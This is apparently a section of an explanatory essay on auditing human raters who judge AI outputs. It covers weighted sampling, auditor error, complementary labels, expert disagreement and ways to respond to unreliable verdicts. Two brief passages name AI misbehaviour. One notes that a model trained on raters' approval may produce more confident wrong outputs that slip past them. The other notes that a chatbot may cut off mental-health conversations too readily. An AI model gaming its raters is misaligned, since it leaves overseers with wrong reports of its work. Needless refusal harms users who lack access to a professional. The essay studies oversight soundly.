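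### How to sample, and how much

Organisers will usually want to check abstentions more often than verdicts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a cheap auditor flags suspicious answers and a more expensive judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. Flagged answers are then over-represented among those reviewed, so the estimate has to weight each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of review.

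In the bug-fix example, the organiser might audit all 100 abstentions but only 200 of the 900 verdicts, and find 45 wrong guesses and 4 wrong verdicts. The unweighted error rate is 49 out of 300, or 16%. Since each verdict had a 200 in 900 chance of being audited, each audited verdict should count 4.5 times. The 4 wrong verdicts then count as 18, and the estimated error rate becomes 63 out of 1,000, the 6.3% in the table.

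Four errors in 200 verdicts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 4.5%. That barely supports a 5% limit, and stricter limits need many more audits. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time AI saves, recommends completing about 3/q audits without finding an error before claiming that a kind of task needs no review, where q is the highest acceptable error rate.

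Audits of related cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, all 140 briefs were free of errors, which gives an upper limit of 2.1% on the error rate if each brief counts as an independent audit. But the briefs came from only 20 packets of material. If the briefs from each packet were either all right or all wrong, the upper limit would be about 14%.

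These numbers apply to each kind of task separately, so a detailed map requires many human ratings. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark that tests chatbots for 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. A group of AI judges evaluates the responses, and people rate a small percentage of them to check the judges. Showing that the judges' error rate is below 1% in every category would take about 300 human ratings per category, or 3,600 in all, even if the judges made no mistakes. *AILUMINATE* lists evaluator uncertainty among the benchmark's limitations.

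An organiser could save money by targeting audits. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) develops algorithms that choose which AI decisions to send to an expert and guarantee that the error rate stays controlled, without assumptions about the data. They needed less expert review than competing methods. But they are designed to keep the final decisions reliable, so an organiser who also wants to estimate the error rate for each kind of task still needs some random checks in each.

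### When the auditors make mistakes

Auditors can be wrong too. Suppose they fault a share s of the wrong verdicts and, mistakenly, a share f of the right ones. If the true error rate is e, the audit will report

s × e + f × (1 − e),

so the organiser can recover e by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by s − f. If auditors fault 30% of verdicts on encryption code, with s at 80% and f at 5%, the true error rate is 0.25/0.75, or 33%.

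The correction works only if the organiser knows s and f, for instance from cases that a panel has settled. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if human reliability is unknown, a single human label per output generally can't determine the true accuracy. The 2% for bug fixes could come from an error rate of 2% with perfect auditors, or from an error rate of 10% with auditors who catch a fifth of the mistakes.

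The estimates also go out of date. A new version of the AI, trained on raters' approval, may draw fewer abstentions and more wrong verdicts. A hundred new audits would be enough to detect a jump in the rate of wrong verdicts from 2% to 10%, but not a rise from 2% to 3%.

### Where stronger checks come from

The most widely applicable stronger check is review by an expert with more time, but at a day per case, auditing 200 verdicts would take one specialist most of a working year.

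Later events sometimes show whether an output was good, as when an attacker finds a flaw in an encryption change that raters approved. But this can take years, and until then nobody can tell sound code from code with an undiscovered flaw. Rejected outputs are rarely used, so events rarely show whether they were good.

Later outcomes may also measure the wrong thing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents can anticipate the research that people go on to publish. It treats later papers as a record of what a research community chose to do rather than what was worth doing, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss. It took expert judgement to find evidence that the gap between the AI and the researchers was more than a difference in taste. Experts who didn't know the source of each idea judged the AI's unmatched proposals less feasible than unmatched human papers.

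Planted errors give an immediate answer, but *Counting the Bandages* warns that they can make detection look better than it is. One reason is that people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. If an organiser plants a bug in every fifth output, raters will expect bugs and may catch a higher share than they would in ordinary work where one output in fifty is flawed.

For mathematics and some software, a program such as Lean can check a proof completely, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. To calibrate raters, an organiser could give them an hour with the ordinary written version of each verified proof and count how many they reject or skip. This measures only their mistakes on valid proofs. Confirmed examples of flawed proofs are harder to get, because when Lean rejects a formal version, the error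 may be in the original argument or in the translation. To learn how often raters approve flawed proofs, the organiser has to plant errors or use claims that have known counterexamples.

If no stronger check exists, e is unknown and the bounds are useless. Raters who abstain on 10% of cases could be right about all of the other 90% or none of them. The organiser can extrapolate from easier tasks. If audits find errors in 2% of verdicts on one-page proofs, 5% on five-page proofs and 11% on ten-page proofs, it would be rash to assume an error rate below 11% at fifty pages. But the trend might not continue, and raters' abstentions can't confirm that it does.

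### Experts who can only rule answers out

An expert who can't name the right answer may still know that one of the options is wrong. For example, a cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from these judgments, which are called "complementary labels".

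Each question has K possible answers, each in one specialist's field. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is the one in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is picked at random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

The organiser then counts how often the AI avoided the ruled-out answer. Let A be the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer, then

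1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

On questions with four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, which evaluators can calculate without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

This estimate is much noisier than one from known answers, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. To match the precision of one known answer, the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out answers. That is 3.5 for an AI that is 80% accurate on four-option questions, and 71 for one that is 20% accurate on sixteen-option questions.

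Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. On American medical licensing questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy on the full set. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was 59.2% and the full-set accuracy was 59.5%. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the close match was partly luck. The method worked poorly when a model had to assign Japanese company reports to 16 industries. With a small sample, the standard deviation was 16 points and the accuracy was roughly 20%.

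They also combined the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the more precise one. On a larger set of company reports, adding 15 complementary labels for every known answer reduced the standard deviation only from 2.9 points to 2.6. That may still be worthwhile where specialists can rule out answers easily. The estimates were good enough to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat manually designed ones on three benchmarks.

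No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the known answers, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists will sometimes fail to recognise a case from their own field. If they miss one in ten, the estimate for an AI with 80% accuracy on four-option questions falls to about 73%. Open-ended work such as a long proof is a bigger obstacle, because it has no list of options for specialists to divide up. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended tasks can be restructured, as when engineers looking for the cause of a failure each rule out their own component.

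Complementary labels can also expose raters' mistakes, even when the raters never abstain. Suppose raters approve 95% of an AI's answers, but its accuracy, estimated from complementary labels, is 70%. Then at least 25% of all the answers must be wrong ones that the raters approved.

### Disagreement as a second signal

If a question has one right answer, two raters who give different answers can't both be right. If they disagree on 20% of such cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, for an average of at least 10%. The organiser can work this out without a stronger check, and the disagreement can reveal confident errors that abstentions miss. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on their error rates, because both raters may make the same mistake.

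Disagreement is harder to interpret when there may be no single right answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. They rated every response, so counting abstentions would have shown no problem. Yet the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30 for each quality. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

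The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly the AI stated its limits. One gave 92% of responses a 2, because few of them reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy. Of the responses that this psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 96% a 2. Both understood the responses, and an expert with more time would not have resolved the disagreement. One of the three psychiatrists told the researchers that there is no objective test for a good response.

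Jafari and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a signal for escalation or more cautious behaviour by the AI. Their data support this better for differences between topics than for overall disagreement, because a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 creates disagreement even on responses that aren't difficult to judge. Ratings deviated from their average by about 0.60 points for responses involving hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Escalating a contested response to a fourth psychiatrist might only add a fourth standard, so the researchers also suggest asking experts to state their approach beforehand and keeping their ratings separate. The study had only three raters, so it shows that such disagreement can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

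The pattern also depended on which AI wrote the response. On the AI's statement of its limits, GPT-5 had the highest average deviation, at 0.92, followed by Grok-4 at 0.76. Findings about where experts disagree on one model may therefore not hold for another.

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so Baig and colleagues used agreement as a substitute for the truth, looking for comparisons between proposals on which other researchers would make the same choice.

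| Judgements kept | Comparisons | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least 2 points out of 5 | 19 | 83% |

This is close to a risk-coverage curve, with agreement in place of accuracy. If the researchers had abstained whenever they lacked strong confidence, they would have skipped about four fifths of the comparisons after discussion. Discussion didn't help without this filter, but their confidence was informative, since agreement was near chance on the comparisons they would have skipped.

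Baig and colleagues also compared proposals on different topics, which gave them a benchmark of 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, covering only 50 of the pairs, is 83%. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and most of the other models were indistinguishable from chance.

The experts' own agreement limits what such a benchmark can measure. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and the label and a second researcher are each right with probability r, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

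r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77,

which gives r = 87%. A perfect judge would then score 87%, and a judge could score higher only by reproducing the labels' mistakes. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, r is lower than 87% and nothing in the data would show it.

Baig and colleagues also used recordings of the discussions to classify the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More time or better information could resolve most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, which an experiment might settle. A further 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable, which an experiment would not settle.

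The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone, or six minutes each. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The low agreement therefore shows the limit of researchers who have six minutes per proposal and a short discussion, and they might do better with a week. But a longer review may not bring consensus. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared proposals written by an AI with ones derived from published papers. They were unanimous in only 5% to 12% of cases, and 18 of 60 comparisons ended in a tie on which proposal was more exciting.

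### What to do where verdicts are unreliable

Once the audit has placed encryption code outside the boundary, the organiser has several ways to respond, and all of them are expensive.

A developer can leave the raters' verdicts on encryption code out of training. This keeps the model from learning from the 270 wrong verdicts, but it also discards 630 right ones. The model will still write encryption code if users ask, based on whatever it learned from other tasks. Leaving the verdicts out therefore makes most sense if the developer also limits what the model may do.

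Escalation keeps the work moving if specialists are available. Specialists need three hours per case, so sending them only the 100 abstentions would take 300 hours and leave all 270 wrong verdicts in place. Having them review all 1,000 encryption changes would take 3,000 hours. The audit shows that the full review is necessary, which the abstentions alone would not have shown.

Breaking a task into smaller parts may bring each part within someone's competence, but the risk of error accumulates. If a change has five parts and raters judge each correctly 98% of the time, independently, they will get all five right only 90% of the time. Raters who check the parts separately will also miss flaws that arise from how sound parts fit together. An AI that splits the task can introduce its own mistakes, as in the experiment by Shi and colleagues where people became less accurate on the questions that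 Gemini had got wrong.

The developer could restrict deployment without any new verdicts, either by barring the model from changing encryption code or by letting it suggest changes that only specialists may apply. People who would have benefited from the restricted uses would lose that benefit. Jafari and colleagues note that if a chatbot cuts off conversations about mental health too readily, it may do most harm to users who have little access to a professional.

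People have a reason to hide abstentions if every "can't judge" sends a case to an expensive specialist or delays a release. Managers may tell raters to use the button sparingly, and raters may learn that abstaining causes trouble. The arrangement in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* counters this by penalising the cheap auditor for any mistake that a random review exposes, so that the auditor doesn't gain by staying silent.

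The penalty has to be large if reviews are rare. Suppose abstaining costs a rater an amount a in lost pay or goodwill, reviewers check a share ρ of verdicts, and an exposed mistake costs L. A rater with confidence p does better to abstain when

ρ × (1 − p) × L > a.

For raters to abstain whenever they are less than 80% confident, the penalty for an error that reviewers catch (L) must be 100 times the loss from abstaining (a) if reviewers check 5% of verdicts, or 25 times if they check 20%. Few organisers could impose such penalties on people, so they would usually find it easier to lower a by paying raters for abstentions and not holding abstentions against them.

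Organisers can also judge a project by its audited error rate instead of its abstention rate. If a manager made raters guess on the 100 bug fixes they had skipped, abstentions would fall to zero, but the error rate among verdicts would rise from 2% to 6.3%, and a large enough random audit would detect the increase. The auditors should not report to the manager who is responsible for delays. Where no stronger check exists, even independent auditors can't tell a forced guess from a sound verdict, so pressure to stop abstaining would remove the warning that abstentions provide, and the audited error rate would not show the added errors.
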